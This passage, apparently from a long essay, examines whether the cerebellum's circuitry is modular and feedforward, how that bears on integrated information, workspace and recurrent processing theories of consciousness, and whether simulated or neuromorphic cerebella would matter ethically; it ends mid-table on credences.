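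Some cells interact without ordinary synapses. Interneurons in the outer layer have gap junctions, small channels that pass current directly between cells. *Structured Connectivity in Cerebellar Inhibitory Networks* (Rieubland, Roth and Häusser, 2014) found these junctions only between cells in the same sagittal plane, the plane along which a microzone runs. Jun and colleagues also describe Purkinje cells that affect their neighbours through the electric fields they generate. This matters for McFadden's theory because it means cerebellar fields influence firing, at least over short distances.

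### What parallel fibres connect

Parallel fibres are the main reason to doubt that the modules are separate. *Computational anatomy* gives a microzone's width as about 0.15 millimetres and a parallel fibre's reach as about 3 millimetres in each direction. A granule cell can therefore signal to Purkinje cells in about 20 microzones on either side of its own.

Whether parallel fibres link microzones or only give them the same input depends partly on which cells belong to a microzone. If the granule cells count as a shared input layer, two microzones that receive signals from the same granule cell share information without either influencing the other. *What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* counts the granule cells underneath a strip of Purkinje cells as part of the microzone. On that definition, a parallel fibre that leaves one microzone and excites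 a Purkinje cell in another does link them.

The link also has a return path, through Golgi cells. A granule cell in microzone A can excite a Golgi cell 2 millimetres away in microzone B, and that Golgi cell inhibits the granule cells around it. Granule cells in B can do the same to those in A. So there should be loops of mutual inhibition between modules several millimetres apart. This follows from the known connections, but we cannot tell from them how strong the effect is.

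The direct links are probably weaker than the anatomy suggests. *Cerebellar Modules and Their Role as Operational Cerebellar Processing Units* reports that 85 per cent of the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells are silent, meaning that they exist but have no detectable effect. It also reports that each microzone connects strongly with only a few places in the granule cell layer, some of them distant. In *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016) mapped such connections by stimulating mouse tissue with light. The patterns were similar across animals but did not strictly follow module boundaries. Distant microzones therefore communicate through a limited set of fairly strong connections, and learning could change which synapses are silent.

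Parallel fibres are still short compared with the human cerebellum. In 2020 Martin Sereno and colleagues reconstructed its surface from scans and unfolded it on a computer into a strip about 10 centimetres wide and almost a metre long. Parallel fibres run across the strip, so a 6-millimetre fibre covers about 6 per cent of its width. A signal can't easily continue past the end of the fibre, because granule cells don't excite one another and a Purkinje cell's collaterals reach only its neighbours.

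Maps made by electron microscopy show the wiring in far more detail, but only in tiny pieces of tissue. In 2023 Tri Nguyen and colleagues published a map of a block of mouse cerebellum less than 0.2 millimetres long. As Jun and colleagues explain, the map showed that pairs of granule cells tended to share mossy fibres, and that pairs of Purkinje cells tended to have similar sets of parallel fibre inputs. Many theorists had assumed that granule cells connect to mossy fibres at random. In a model based on the map, the redundancy in these connections made the circuit more resistant to noise while only slightly reducing its ability to tell similar patterns apart.

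A newer map, *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, also distinguishes chemical types of mossy fibre. *Cerebellar computations across the lifespan*, an editorial about this and other work, reports that individual granule cells tend to receive input from particular types. Neither result supports the idea that the cerebellar cortex is a uniform sheet of interchangeable connections. But a map less than 0.2 millimetres long contains about 3 per cent of a 6-millimetre parallel fibre, so it can't show how distant microzones are connected. To show that, researchers would have to map a much longer piece of tissue and find out which of its synapses work.

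### Loops through the nuclei and the inferior olive

The cerebellar nuclei send some of their output back to the cerebellar cortex. *Excitatory Cerebellar Nucleocortical Circuit Provides Internal Amplification during Associative Conditioning* (Gao, Proietti-Onori and colleagues, 2016) studied this route in mice that had learned to blink at a light. The returning fibres end as mossy fibres and excite granule cells and Golgi cells. Of 88 cells in the nuclei that projected to the part of the cortex studied, 74 also projected to the red nucleus, a midbrain structure on the pathway that makes the eye blink. These 74 cells therefore send the cortex a copy of the command they send towards the muscles.

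The returning signal tends to strengthen itself. It excites granule cells, which excite interneurons, which inhibit Purkinje cells. The Purkinje cells then inhibit the nuclei less, so the nuclei fire more. When Gao and colleagues used light to suppress the returning fibres, the learned blinks became 32 per cent smaller. Five days of training also increased the density of the fibres' small side contacts by about 70 per cent, so learning seems to strengthen this loop.

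Most of the feedback stays within one type of module. About 90 per cent of the returning fibres ended in stripes of the same chemical type as the stripes that supply that part of the nuclei. Many microzones share a chemical type, so this figure doesn't show that each fibre returns to its own microzone. However, a finer tracing experiment found returning fibres lined up with Purkinje cells that project to the same small area. Some fibres also went to the other side of the cerebellum, but much less densely. *Cerebellum Lecture* describes a second, inhibitory set of returning fibres, which act on some of the Golgi cells.

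Another loop runs through the inferior olive, the source of the climbing fibres. Purkinje cells inhibit the nuclei, some cells in the nuclei inhibit the olive, and climbing fibres excite Purkinje cells. *Gating by Memory* cites estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of the output cells in the nuclei inhibit the olive. It describes the circuits as largely closed, because each group of olive cells sends climbing fibres to the Purkinje cells that influence it. The loop seems to keep activity steady. If Purkinje cells fire less, the nuclei inhibit the olive more, fewer climbing fibre signals arrive, and the Purkinje cells' ordinary firing recovers.

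Gap junctions connect cells in the olive, so groups of these cells fire together and activate a whole microzone at once. If this coupling extended across the boundary between two groups, it could also link neighbouring microzones. Inhibitory fibres from the nuclei end beside many of these junctions, where they can probably adjust the coupling. But a climbing fibre usually fires only about once a second, so it can carry far less information than the mossy fibres. The loop through the olive also leaves the cerebellum, and cutting the climbing fibres would break it without affecting the connections inside the cerebellar cortex.

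### The loop with the cerebral cortex

The longest loop runs from the cerebral cortex through the pons to the cerebellar cortex and nuclei, then back through the thalamus. In *A cortico-cerebellar loop for motor planning*, Gao, Davis and colleagues (2018) tested whether a mouse needs this loop to remember what it is about to do. Each mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, waited 1.3 seconds, and then licked to the left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, many neurons in part of the frontal cortex and in the cerebellar nuclei fired differently before a left lick than before a right one.

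Gao and colleagues then interrupted the loop in two places. When they silenced the frontal area, activity in the cerebellar nuclei no longer differed between left and right trials. When they silenced the nuclei, activity in the frontal area no longer predicted which way the mouse would lick, although the average firing rate there hardly changed (4.15 impulses a second normally and 4.39 with the nuclei silenced).

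The mice also made more mistakes, even when the disturbance had ended 0.8 seconds before the movement. Once they began licking, they licked normally. Disturbing the fastigial nucleus destroyed the plan, but disturbing the dentate nucleus, only about 1.5 millimetres away, had little effect, so it is unlikely that the mice chose wrongly just because light had disturbed their brains.

In *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, Zhu, Hasanbegović and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratories, looked for the parts of the cerebellar cortex that belong to this loop. They found that most of the wiring did not form closed loops. The frontal area sent signals to large parts of the cerebellar cortex, but mostly different parts sent signals back. Of 1,366 neurons they recorded there, only 134 fired differently for left and right during the wait, while 402 did so during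 the movement. The planning signals were strongest in the few patches that both received signals from the frontal area and sent signals back. Disturbing those patches disrupted the frontal cortex's plan for longer than disturbing patches with only one of the two connections.

A study of monkeys had different results. In 2019 Abdulraheem Nashef and colleagues temporarily blocked output from the cerebellum while monkeys reached for targets. The monkeys' movements became badly timed and poorly coordinated, and neurons in the motor cortex lost their usual burst of activity at the start of movement. But these neurons kept their preferences for particular directions, and their early preparatory activity was mostly intact. The block may have spared the fastigial nucleus, because the bundle it acted on mainly carries fibres from the other nuclei. Until someone silences the fastigial nucleus in monkeys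 during a similar task, we can't assume that primates need the cerebellum to keep a plan in mind.

Even in mice, the plan's dependence on the cerebellum doesn't mean the cerebellum contributes to an experience of planning. When the nuclei were silenced, the frontal cortex also lost the plan, so any change in experience could have arisen there. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* offers the more cautious interpretation that cerebellar output modulates recurrent activity in the cerebral cortex. The task also required the loop to preserve only one bit of information, left or right, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop carries more, though it may carry much more.

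### What remains of the two claims

Neither the cerebellar cortex nor the cerebellum as a whole is purely feedforward. It is still defensible to claim that the cerebellar cortex has little long-range excitatory feedback. Granule cells excite only inhibitory cells, so any loop that includes a granule cell must also include an inhibitory cell. This is true even of the loop through the nuclei, because its signals have to pass through Purkinje cells, which are inhibitory. The main possible exception is a ring of unipolar brush cells, which could form a loop without inhibitory cells. In the cerebral cortex, by contrast, loops made up only of excitatory cells are common.

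"Modular" describes the cerebellum's teaching signals, output and most of its feedback reasonably well, but it describes the ordinary input poorly, and it is doubtful whether it fits the connections that parallel fibres make between microzones. These findings affect each kind of theory of consciousness differently.

| Finding | If consciousness needs any feedback | If it needs strong integration | If it needs broadcasting |
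|---|---|---|---|
| Golgi cells and Purkinje collaterals feed back | The cerebellar cortex qualifies | Cells inside a module interact more | No change |
| The nuclei excite granule cells | The cerebellum qualifies, with signals returning from a later stage | Modules gain more than the links between them | No change |
| The olive forms closed loops | The cerebellum and olive qualify together | Coupled olive cells might weakly link modules | No change |
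| Parallel fibres cross about 40 microzones | No change, unless Golgi cells complete a loop | Many weak links might add up | Signals spread locally, but not to memory or speech |
| The cerebellum and frontal cortex sustain a plan together | They qualify together | Some cerebellar patches might join the person's main complex | The cerebellum may help to keep information in the workspace |

The cerebellum's feedback loops are a bigger problem for recurrent processing theory than for the other theories. Even if its defenders discount the inhibitory loops and require an excitatory signal from a later stage, the cerebellar nuclei send such a signal to granule cells. Defenders could exclude nearly all of the cerebellum by requiring every cell in the loop to be excitatory, but the masking experiments do not show that such a loop is necessary.

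Loops through the nuclei and the Golgi cells let signals in the cerebellum travel both ways, so proponents of integrated information theory can no longer say it lacks consciousness because its signals never return. They have to rely instead on the claim that the links between its modules are weak, as Tononi did in 2004.

Parallel fibres make it harder to say how weak the links between modules must be for the modules to count as separate, because they can link each module to many others. In the earlier row of modules, each has a Φ of 20 bits on the 2004 definition. If each also exchanges a tenth of a bit with each of the 20 modules on either side, a cut through the middle of a long row separates 210 linked pairs: one pair of immediate neighbours, two pairs that are two places apart, and so on up to 20 pairs that are 20 places apart. If their effects add up, 21 bits cross the cut. That is more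 than the Φ of a single module, so the modules would belong to a larger complex even though each link is tiny.

Cutting the sheet in the direction of the parallel fibres would spare them but sever the Purkinje collaterals and interneuron connections that run along each microzone. Because its connections run both across and along the sheet, the cerebellar cortex looks like the grid of logic gates that Tononi accepted as conscious. The main difference is reliability. A gate in his grid always responds to its neighbours, while one granule cell has little effect on a Purkinje cell with hundreds of thousands of other inputs. A wiring diagram alone therefore can't show that the cerebellum has a low Φ.

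Workspace theory has the least trouble with these discoveries, because none of the loops gives the cerebellar cortex its own workspace. If people need the cerebellum to keep a plan in mind, it could support the workspace without being part of it. But this would make the workspace's boundary less clear, since theorists would have to explain why the frontal half of the loop belongs to the workspace and the cerebellar half doesn't.

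### The measurement that would decide the matter

Researchers could test how modular the cerebellum is with Tononi's method of stimulating some neurons while recording from others. They would cut the loops that run outside the cerebellum, stimulate one microzone, and measure how much activity changes in distant ones. If the loops were intact, a signal could leave one microzone, pass through the thalamus and cerebral cortex, and return to another, making the two seem connected inside the cerebellum even if they were not.

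In 1998 Dana Cohen and Yosef Yarom kept a guinea pig's cerebellum alive outside the body and used a dye to make its electrical activity visible. Stimulating the surface produced a beam of activity along the parallel fibres, but stimulating mossy fibres produced a patch that didn't spread. *The role of interneurons in shaping purkinje cell responses* describes a similar contrast in earlier experiments, in which electrically stimulating the surface excited Purkinje cells along the beam, while stimulating the body excited them in patches. Mossy fibres are the natural route for signals, so these results support the modular view. However, the dye records the combined activity of many cells, so it could miss small but informative changes in a few distant Purkinje cells.

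A modern version would use light to activate many different patterns of granule cells in one patch and record individual cells at increasing distances. Researchers would then test how many of the patterns they could tell apart from the distant cells alone. If a patch 2 millimetres away always responded in the same way, its response would carry almost no information about which pattern had occurred, however strong it was. They would also have to stimulate the distant patch and record from the first, because integrated information theory requires the two patches to affect each other.

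They should also repeat the measurements, first with the fibres returning from the nuclei active and then with them silenced, to separate the loops of the whole cerebellum from those of its cortex. If distant cells could distinguish hardly any patterns in either case, the cerebellum would be modular in the sense Tononi's explanation needs. If they could distinguish many, and the effects went both ways, his explanation would fail.

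## Whether a simulated cerebellum keeps the features that matter

A researcher can set the state of any cell in a computer model of the cerebellum and read the state of all the others. This makes it easy to stimulate one patch and record every distant cell that responds, which nobody can yet do in a living human cerebellum. The results are informative only if the model has the cerebellum's actual connections. Even if wiring keeps a living cerebellum unconscious, the same wiring might not affect whether a simulated one is conscious.

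### The cerebellum on the K computer

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes the first simulation of a human-sized cerebellum. The model had about 68.6 billion neurons, close to the 69 billion that Herculano-Houzel reported, and about 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran on all 82,944 nodes of K, a Japanese supercomputer, each node being an eight-core processor with its own memory.

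The model represents the cerebellar cortex as a flat sheet divided into tiles of one square millimetre, with one tile per node. Each tile contains 819,200 granule cells, 1,024 Purkinje cells, several thousand inhibitory interneurons, 1,024 cells of the cerebellar nuclei and one cell of the inferior olive.

Every neuron is a point without dendrites, and the program stores its voltage V as a number. Ten thousand times per simulated second, it updates that number by a rule that amounts to

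new V = V + (0.1/τ) × (V_rest − V) + effect of inputs

Here τ is a time constant in milliseconds and V_rest is the voltage a cell returns to when it gets no input. For a granule cell, τ is 7.2 and V_rest is −58 millivolts, so without input the voltage moves 1/72 of the way back to rest at each step. If inputs raise it to −35 millivolts, the program records an impulse, resets the voltage to −70 millivolts and sends the impulse to the connected cells.

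The simulation connects cells at random, with probabilities that depend on distance. A Golgi cell, for example, has a 4 per cent chance of contacting a granule cell right beside it, and the chance falls with distance along a bell curve. All connections between the same two types of cell have the same strength.

Yamaura and colleagues tested the model on the optokinetic response, the reflex that turns the eyes to follow a slowly moving scene. They fed in a signal that rose and fell as if the scene were swinging from side to side. The Purkinje cells' firing rose and fell with a range of 50 to 80 impulses a second, similar to recordings from rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. The cells that would drive the eye muscles also responded rhythmically. The model did not include eyes and received no error signal through its climbing fibres.

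Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds. The model could not learn. Yamaura and colleagues note that learning a movement takes hours or days, which would be impractical to simulate at that speed. They expected K's successor, Fugaku, to run the model in real time, but the hundredfold increase in computing power they cite would by itself leave the model almost six times slower than real time.

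### Where the model differs from a cerebellum

The model has about the right total number of neurons but in the wrong proportions. It has 85 million Purkinje cells, three times the 28 million in the men's brains that Walløe and colleagues reviewed. According to the published connection rules, each simulated cell receives several thousand parallel fibre inputs, while a human Purkinje cell receives hundreds of thousands.

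For theories that depend on modularity, the length of the parallel fibres matters more. In the model they span about 1 millimetre, much less than in rats or monkeys. In the earlier row of microzones, fibres about 6 millimetres long created links totalling 21 bits across a cut, just enough to join the microzones into a larger complex. Fibres of 1 millimetre reach only about three microzones on either side, so the cut would cross six linked pairs, totalling 0.6 bits, and the microzones would remain separate.

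The short fibres suit the simulator, which Yamaura and colleagues say is efficient because each tile exchanges impulses only with its neighbours. They add that this relies on a strong assumption that most connections are short. A finding that disturbances stay local in this model would therefore partly reflect how the programmers divided the computation.

The model also leaves out several feedback loops. Its nuclei do not connect back to the granule cells or the inferior olive, and its Purkinje cells do not inhibit one another. It does include the loop between granule cells and Golgi cells, which makes different granule cells burst at different times when the input is strong and constant. But its Golgi cells fire only once every ten seconds at rest, compared with two to 25 times a second in rodents. The simulated cerebellum is therefore closer than a real one to the one-way, modular structure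 described in the textbook argument.

Real microzones may also work together more than the model suggests. *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* cites imaging by Michikawa and colleagues in which all microzones were always active at the same time. Shared input could cause this without any microzone influencing another, so the finding does not refute modularity. A model with accurate long-range connections could help show whether the microzones influence one another or only share input.

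### Newer models and the missing person

Recent models are more detailed but much smaller. *Cerebellar tonic inhibition orchestrates the maturation of information processing and motor coordination*, from 2026, simulates a 1.5 by 0.7 millimetre patch of the granule cell layer, roughly the area of one of K's tiles, with about 0.8 million granule cells and 2,000 Golgi cells. It fits the patch's inhibitory connections to recordings from young and adult mice, with and without the Best1 gene. The patch contains no Purkinje cells, so the model has no output from the cerebellar cortex.

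*Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model that includes Purkinje cells, cerebellar nuclei and the inferior olive. The model has two groups of cells, one for a signal to act and one for a signal to hold back. Each group has 2,000 granule cells and 100 cells of each other type.

Computers are no longer the main limit on the size of a simulation. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about 19 times as many as in K's cerebellum. But a simulator can handle that many connections even if nobody knows where a real brain's connections go.

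None of these models is an emulation, which would have to copy the cells and connections of one particular nervous system closely enough to reproduce its activity. Yamaura and colleagues built a cerebellum from average densities, many of them measured in animals, and random connections. Running their program with a different random seed would produce a different cerebellum, and neither would be a copy of any particular person's. A person's cerebellum stores what she has learned largely in the differing strengths of its synapses, so a model in which all the connections of a type are equally strong can't contain her way of walking or speaking.

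The data for an emulation do not exist. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes severe data constraints on models of the human brain, unlike models of fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains. *The Cerebellar Connectome* (2026) combines more than 7,800 published studies that traced nerve fibres. It shows well which regions connect and how strongly, but it pools data from many animals and does not specify the individual synapses of any one of them.

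Making the model more realistic would also weaken the case that it is unconscious. To turn K's cerebellum into an emulation, programmers would have to lengthen its parallel fibres and add the returning fibres from the nuclei. These features are the reason to doubt that the living cerebellum is modular and that signals flow through it in only one direction. A conclusion about the present model would therefore not automatically apply to the emulation.

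### Why simulated wiring doesn't count for integrated information theory

All this assumes that the wiring described in a program is what matters. That assumption conflicts with integrated information theory, which offers the most elaborate account of why the cerebellum's wiring would not support consciousness. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star. A program can calculate how a giant star bends space and time, but running it does not bend them around the computer. They hold that consciousness likewise requires real causes and effects among physical parts, and that simulated neurons lack these.

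The theory can still be applied to the computer, which is a real physical system, but the elements to analyse are then its transistors or other hardware. Tononi and Koch suspect that the hardware would break up into many tiny complexes with low Φ, because each transistor has few inputs and outputs. They also expect the hardware's causal power to be greatest at the timescale of the computer's clock, which is much faster than the tenth of a second or so at which human experience seems to unfold.

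In the earlier example of two cells that copy each other, physical cells act on each other directly. In a program, two memory locations hold the cells' states. The processor reads the first, writes the result for the second, and then uses the same transistors for another pair. No lasting physical link between the two locations corresponds to the link between the cells. On the K computer, each core updated about 100,000 neurons this way.

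In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through a small example of a computer simulating another system. The simulated system was four logic gates that formed a single complex, and a computer of 117 gates reproduced everything they did (gate counts from *Only what exists can cause*, 2022). The computer as a whole had no integrated information, and the small complexes inside it did not resemble the system it simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that this result holds whatever the simulated system does.

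On this theory, a simulated cerebellum running on an ordinary computer lacks consciousness because of the computer's physical structure, not because the simulated modules barely interact. Adding rich connections between the modules would not make the simulation conscious, because the same transistors would just update a different list of numbers in sequence.

The inference from 117 gates to a supercomputer is less certain. K's nodes were physically connected and worked in parallel, each simulating a patch of the sheet. A note in the preprint of *Consciousness* allows that whole computers could in principle act as single elements, and that a network of them could be arranged to have a high Φ, although the internet is not arranged that way. Nobody has calculated Φ for a machine like K. Even if K's nodes formed a complex, it would have 82,944 elements and would not reproduce the wiring of the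 billions of neurons inside the patches.

Many functionalists would reject the comparison with a star, because a simulated pocket calculator does add, even though a simulated star exerts no gravity. Whether a simulated brain is conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like addition or gravity, which the comparison doesn't settle. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If consciousness depends on biochemistry, a digital brain would not be conscious, for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast makes no sugar. If it depends on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, a digital system might be conscious, provided that the machine actually has that pattern.

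Another objection is based on a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that respond in the same way. She would never report a change, so it seems odd to say that her experience had vanished. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) makes this kind of argument against integrated information theory's verdict on simulated brains. The argument has some force for the cerebral cortex but very little for the cerebellum, because nobody could report any experience the cerebellum itself might have.

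### The verdicts of other theories

Theories that define consciousness by what a system does can take a program's organisation into account. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional computers appear able to implement features of a workspace, such as selecting information and distributing it for further processing. K's cerebellum has no workspace, so under workspace theory it would have the same status as the biological cerebellum. Connecting the program to simulated systems for memory, planning and speech could change this, so the connected system would need its own assessment.

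Recurrent processing theory can be read in two ways. If feedback has to be physical, the simulated loops don't count, and whether the simulation is conscious under the theory depends on the hardware. If a pattern of influence in the program is enough, even K's simple loop through Golgi cells might count, unless the theory requires excitatory feedback from a later stage.

The theory of Aru and colleagues can also be read in more than one way. If consciousness requires living layer 5 pyramidal cells, no program can be conscious. But a sufficiently detailed simulation of the cortex might be conscious if all that matters is how those cells combine two streams of input. The point neurons in K's model could not represent that mechanism, because they have no dendrites to keep the streams separate.

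McFadden's field theory is the least compatible with digital consciousness. A program could calculate the electric field around every simulated Purkinje cell, but the computer's own field would come from currents in its chips and have a different shape. Engineers also design processors so that stray fields don't affect the results, whereas McFadden thinks the brain's field influences which neurons fire.

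Apart from integrated information theory's verdict, the entries in this table are inferences from the theories.

| Theory | What decides whether the digital system is conscious | Cerebellum simulated on an ordinary computer | Does it separate this from a simulated cortex on the same machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Physical causes and effects in the hardware | Little or no experience, whatever the simulated wiring | Hardly |
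| Recurrent processing, functional reading | Feedback in the simulated network | Depends on whether inhibitory loops count | Yes, if it requires excitatory feedback |
| Global workspace | Selection and broadcasting of information | None without a workspace | Yes, if the cortical model has a workspace |
| Higher-order | Representation of the system's own states | None without such representations | Yes, if the cortical model has them |
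| Pyramidal cells, biological reading | Living cells of the right type | None | No |
| Electromagnetic field | The physical field and its influence on the system | None from simulated fields | No |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to use the cerebellum as a guide to simulation. Yamaura and colleagues describe a cortical model, built with the same software, that ran on 63,504 of K's nodes and had 6.04 billion neurons, about a third of the number in a human cortex. Integrated information theory gives almost no reason to consider either the cerebellar or the cortical model safer, because it implies that both had next to no experience. This holds even though the cerebellar model's modules interact less, a difference to which the theory attaches most importance in living brains.

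A supporter of such a ranking could apply the theory's formula to the simulated network and ignore the computer running it. Tononi and Koch explicitly reject this, calling the simulated value of Φ virtual. One could still hold that virtual integration is what matters, but that is a different theory and needs its own defence. The clinical evidence can't provide that defence, because organisation and physical wiring always occur together in a brain, and a patient without a cerebellum lacks both.

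### Chips wired like brains

The conclusion could be different for neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous systems in their hardware. According to the same note in the preprint of *Consciousness*, a hardware model of the human brain might one day approximate our level of consciousness, provided it did not rely on software running on a digital computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are.

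Running a simulated cerebellum on hardware called "neuromorphic" doesn't guarantee that it keeps the features that matter. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* describes a cerebellar model on SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small processors that exchange impulses as short digital messages. Each processor runs a program that updates many neurons in turn. Under integrated information theory, SpiNNaker is much closer to K than to a cerebellum, even though it was designed to simulate brains.

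Other chips give each neuron its own electronic circuit. If every connection were also a separate physical link, the wiring would be part of the hardware, and the theory would apply to the chip much as it does to tissue. Ranking the circuits would then make sense again, because a chip that copied a cortical circuit could have a high Φ, while one that copied separate cerebellar modules would have many small complexes at most.

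Real designs often fall between these cases. Many chips send impulses from different neurons along shared lines, each with a digital address for its destination. Such lines could connect modules that are separate in the cerebellum, or replace direct links between neurons with links through a router. Human Purkinje cells also have far more inputs than the artificial neurons on existing chips, so engineers would have to combine signals in intermediate circuits that the brain does not have.

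An extreme example shows that a simulation's score under integrated information theory can depend on the hardware. *Container-based framework for large-scale spiking network simulation*, from 2026, models 1,070 mossy fibres that excite 3,925 granule cells, and runs 280 independent copies to make a network of over a million cells. Signals travel one way. Later versions of the theory would give this network a score of zero if engineers built it with separate wires. But if all the copies ran through one shared router, the physical system might contain feedback and links between copies that the model lacks.

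Engineers could check this more easily than anatomists can check a cerebellum, because they have the chip's complete circuit diagram and can disturb one component at a time while recording the others. They would have to include the routers, memory and control circuits as well as the components that stand for neurons.

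## Using cerebellar features to decide which circuits to emulate first

On some theories of consciousness, what a program simulates makes no difference to whether it is conscious when run on an ordinary computer, but on others the program's organisation matters. If organisation might matter, there is reason to care which brain circuits researchers emulate first. One proposal is to start with circuits that resemble the cerebellum in the respects that might keep it unconscious, and to add circuits with other features later, under stricter safeguards.

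The strongest case for emulating the cerebellum first doesn't depend on proof that it is unconscious. Researchers have to start with some circuit, whether or not they think about welfare, and the cerebellum would be a good one to learn on. Its cells repeat the same pattern over a huge area, so a method that works on one patch should work on the next. Researchers could also test whether an emulation learns to time a blink, which a cerebellar circuit can do without a forebrain. And people have lived without a cerebellum and stayed conscious, which theories of consciousness that otherwise disagree can explain.

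Emulating circuits in the wrong order could do great harm. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises several philosophers' worry that researchers might accidentally create artificial suffering on an enormous scale, either through engineering errors or because they fail to notice that a system has become conscious. Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness for this reason, while John Basl favours milder measures. A cautious order of work is a milder measure that lets some emulation go ahead now.

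### Who has proposed something similar

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, gives the example of an experiment that would be too painful for a living animal. It may also be too painful for an emulated one, and since nobody can know, researchers should play safe. We can infer from Sandberg's principle that the analogy could also cover parts of animals. Laboratories keep pieces of cerebellum alive without treating them as animals, so by the same analogy an emulated piece would need little protection.

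The philosopher Jonathan Birch comes closer to the proposal in his work on brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), he defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He sets out five positions on what it requires, ranging from mechanisms found only in primates to midbrain circuits or their equivalents in insects. He thinks policymakers should take all five seriously, and none of them gives the cerebellum a role. Birch uses the cerebellum to show that evidence can exclude a theory, since someone guessing the seat of consciousness from neuron counts would wrongly pick it. He slightly overstates the clinical evidence by describing the cognitive development of Yu's patient as otherwise normal, although she had mild mental impairment.

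In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch applies these ideas to policy. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to guide precautions. A system that doesn't meet this standard but might after further study is an investigation priority. He wants licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, and rules that keep ahead of the technology. The proposal to emulate the cerebellum first is an extrapolation from these ideas and does not come from Birch or Sandberg.

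People who work on emulation mostly think about what to emulate first in terms of size and cost. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* deliberately leaves out ethics and consciousness. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), discusses brains of under a million neurons first. It estimates that such a project would cost a few hundred million dollars or less and would show, before anyone attempts a mammal, which structures a model needs.

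The two orders conflict at the first step. Small complete brains belong to animals such as fruit flies, and Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI. A square millimetre of cerebellum can contain several times as many neurons as a fly's brain, but it doesn't have to satisfy hunger or escape predators.

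This choice is already a practical one. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports that the company Eon Systems has connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body and aims to model mouse and human brains next. Braathen notes in a forum post, *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, that the model uses simplified neurons and does not seem to be a full copy of the fly's brain.

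Organoid researchers already tend to worry more as they join more brain regions. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* argues that organoids modelled on a single region are unlikely to be conscious if consciousness needs a broad network. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Hank Greely says he is not worried yet, but imagines 20 selected organoids joined into something the size of the brain of a mouse, an animal that almost certainly feels pain.

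### Five questions about a circuit

To apply the proposal to other circuits, researchers need to turn the cerebellum's features into questions they can ask about any circuit. The table lists five such questions, with answers for three possible emulations. The first is a patch of cerebellar cortex that receives recorded mossy fibre signals. The second is a whole cerebellum, with its nuclei and inferior olive, that also receives recorded signals. The third is a cerebellum connected to a simulated forebrain and body.

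| Question | Theory that makes it relevant | Patch | Whole cerebellum | With forebrain and body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do excitatory cells in distant parts keep one another active? | Recurrent processing, on a strict reading | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Does disturbing one part change distant parts in many different ways? | Integrated information, if it applied to programs | Only over short distances | Uncertain | Yes |
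| Can memory, planning and action all use the same information? | Global workspace | No | No | Yes |
| Does the system treat some of its states as better for it than others? | Midbrain theories of feeling | No | It registers errors | Yes |
| Do its outputs change its later inputs through a body? | Midbrain theories of feeling | No | No | Yes |

The first three questions come from theories already discussed, and the last two come from theories that put the source of consciousness below the cortex. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's version. Animals have many competing needs, such as food, sleep and safety, and must keep deciding which comes first. Solms thinks that feelings evolved to guide those decisions and that feeling is the most basic kind of consciousness. The cerebellum corrects movements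 towards goals that other parts of the brain have chosen, so it doesn't have to choose between competing needs.

For most other theories, the question about better and worse states is more about suffering than about experience. Fischer and colleagues note that a conscious state may feel neither good nor bad, so a system could have experiences without having any welfare. Birch adds that Tononi's group has not yet offered a theory of what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

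A "no" to the question about the body is only weak reassurance, because dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from their bodies. Disconnection might even be harmful, since *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* suggests that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation. The body matters mainly because it creates competing needs.

Birch's test for organoids is whether they have a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The inferior olive is in the brainstem but does not perform these functions, so including it would not make an emulated cerebellum a sentience candidate under this test. A simulated forebrain would need a component to switch it between sleeping and waking states, and that component might well count as an artificial equivalent.

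The list omits higher-order representation and the special properties of layer 5 pyramidal cells, which someone who favours theories based on them would want to add. Each of the three emulations would get the same answer to these extra questions as to the one about memory, planning and action.

### Putting numbers on the three cases

The next table uses invented credences to show how an estimate works. The weights are the probabilities that each view of consciousness is right. The other figures are the probabilities that each emulation has experience, assuming that view is right and software can have experience.

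| What experience requires | Weight | Patch | Whole cerebellum | With forebrain and body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
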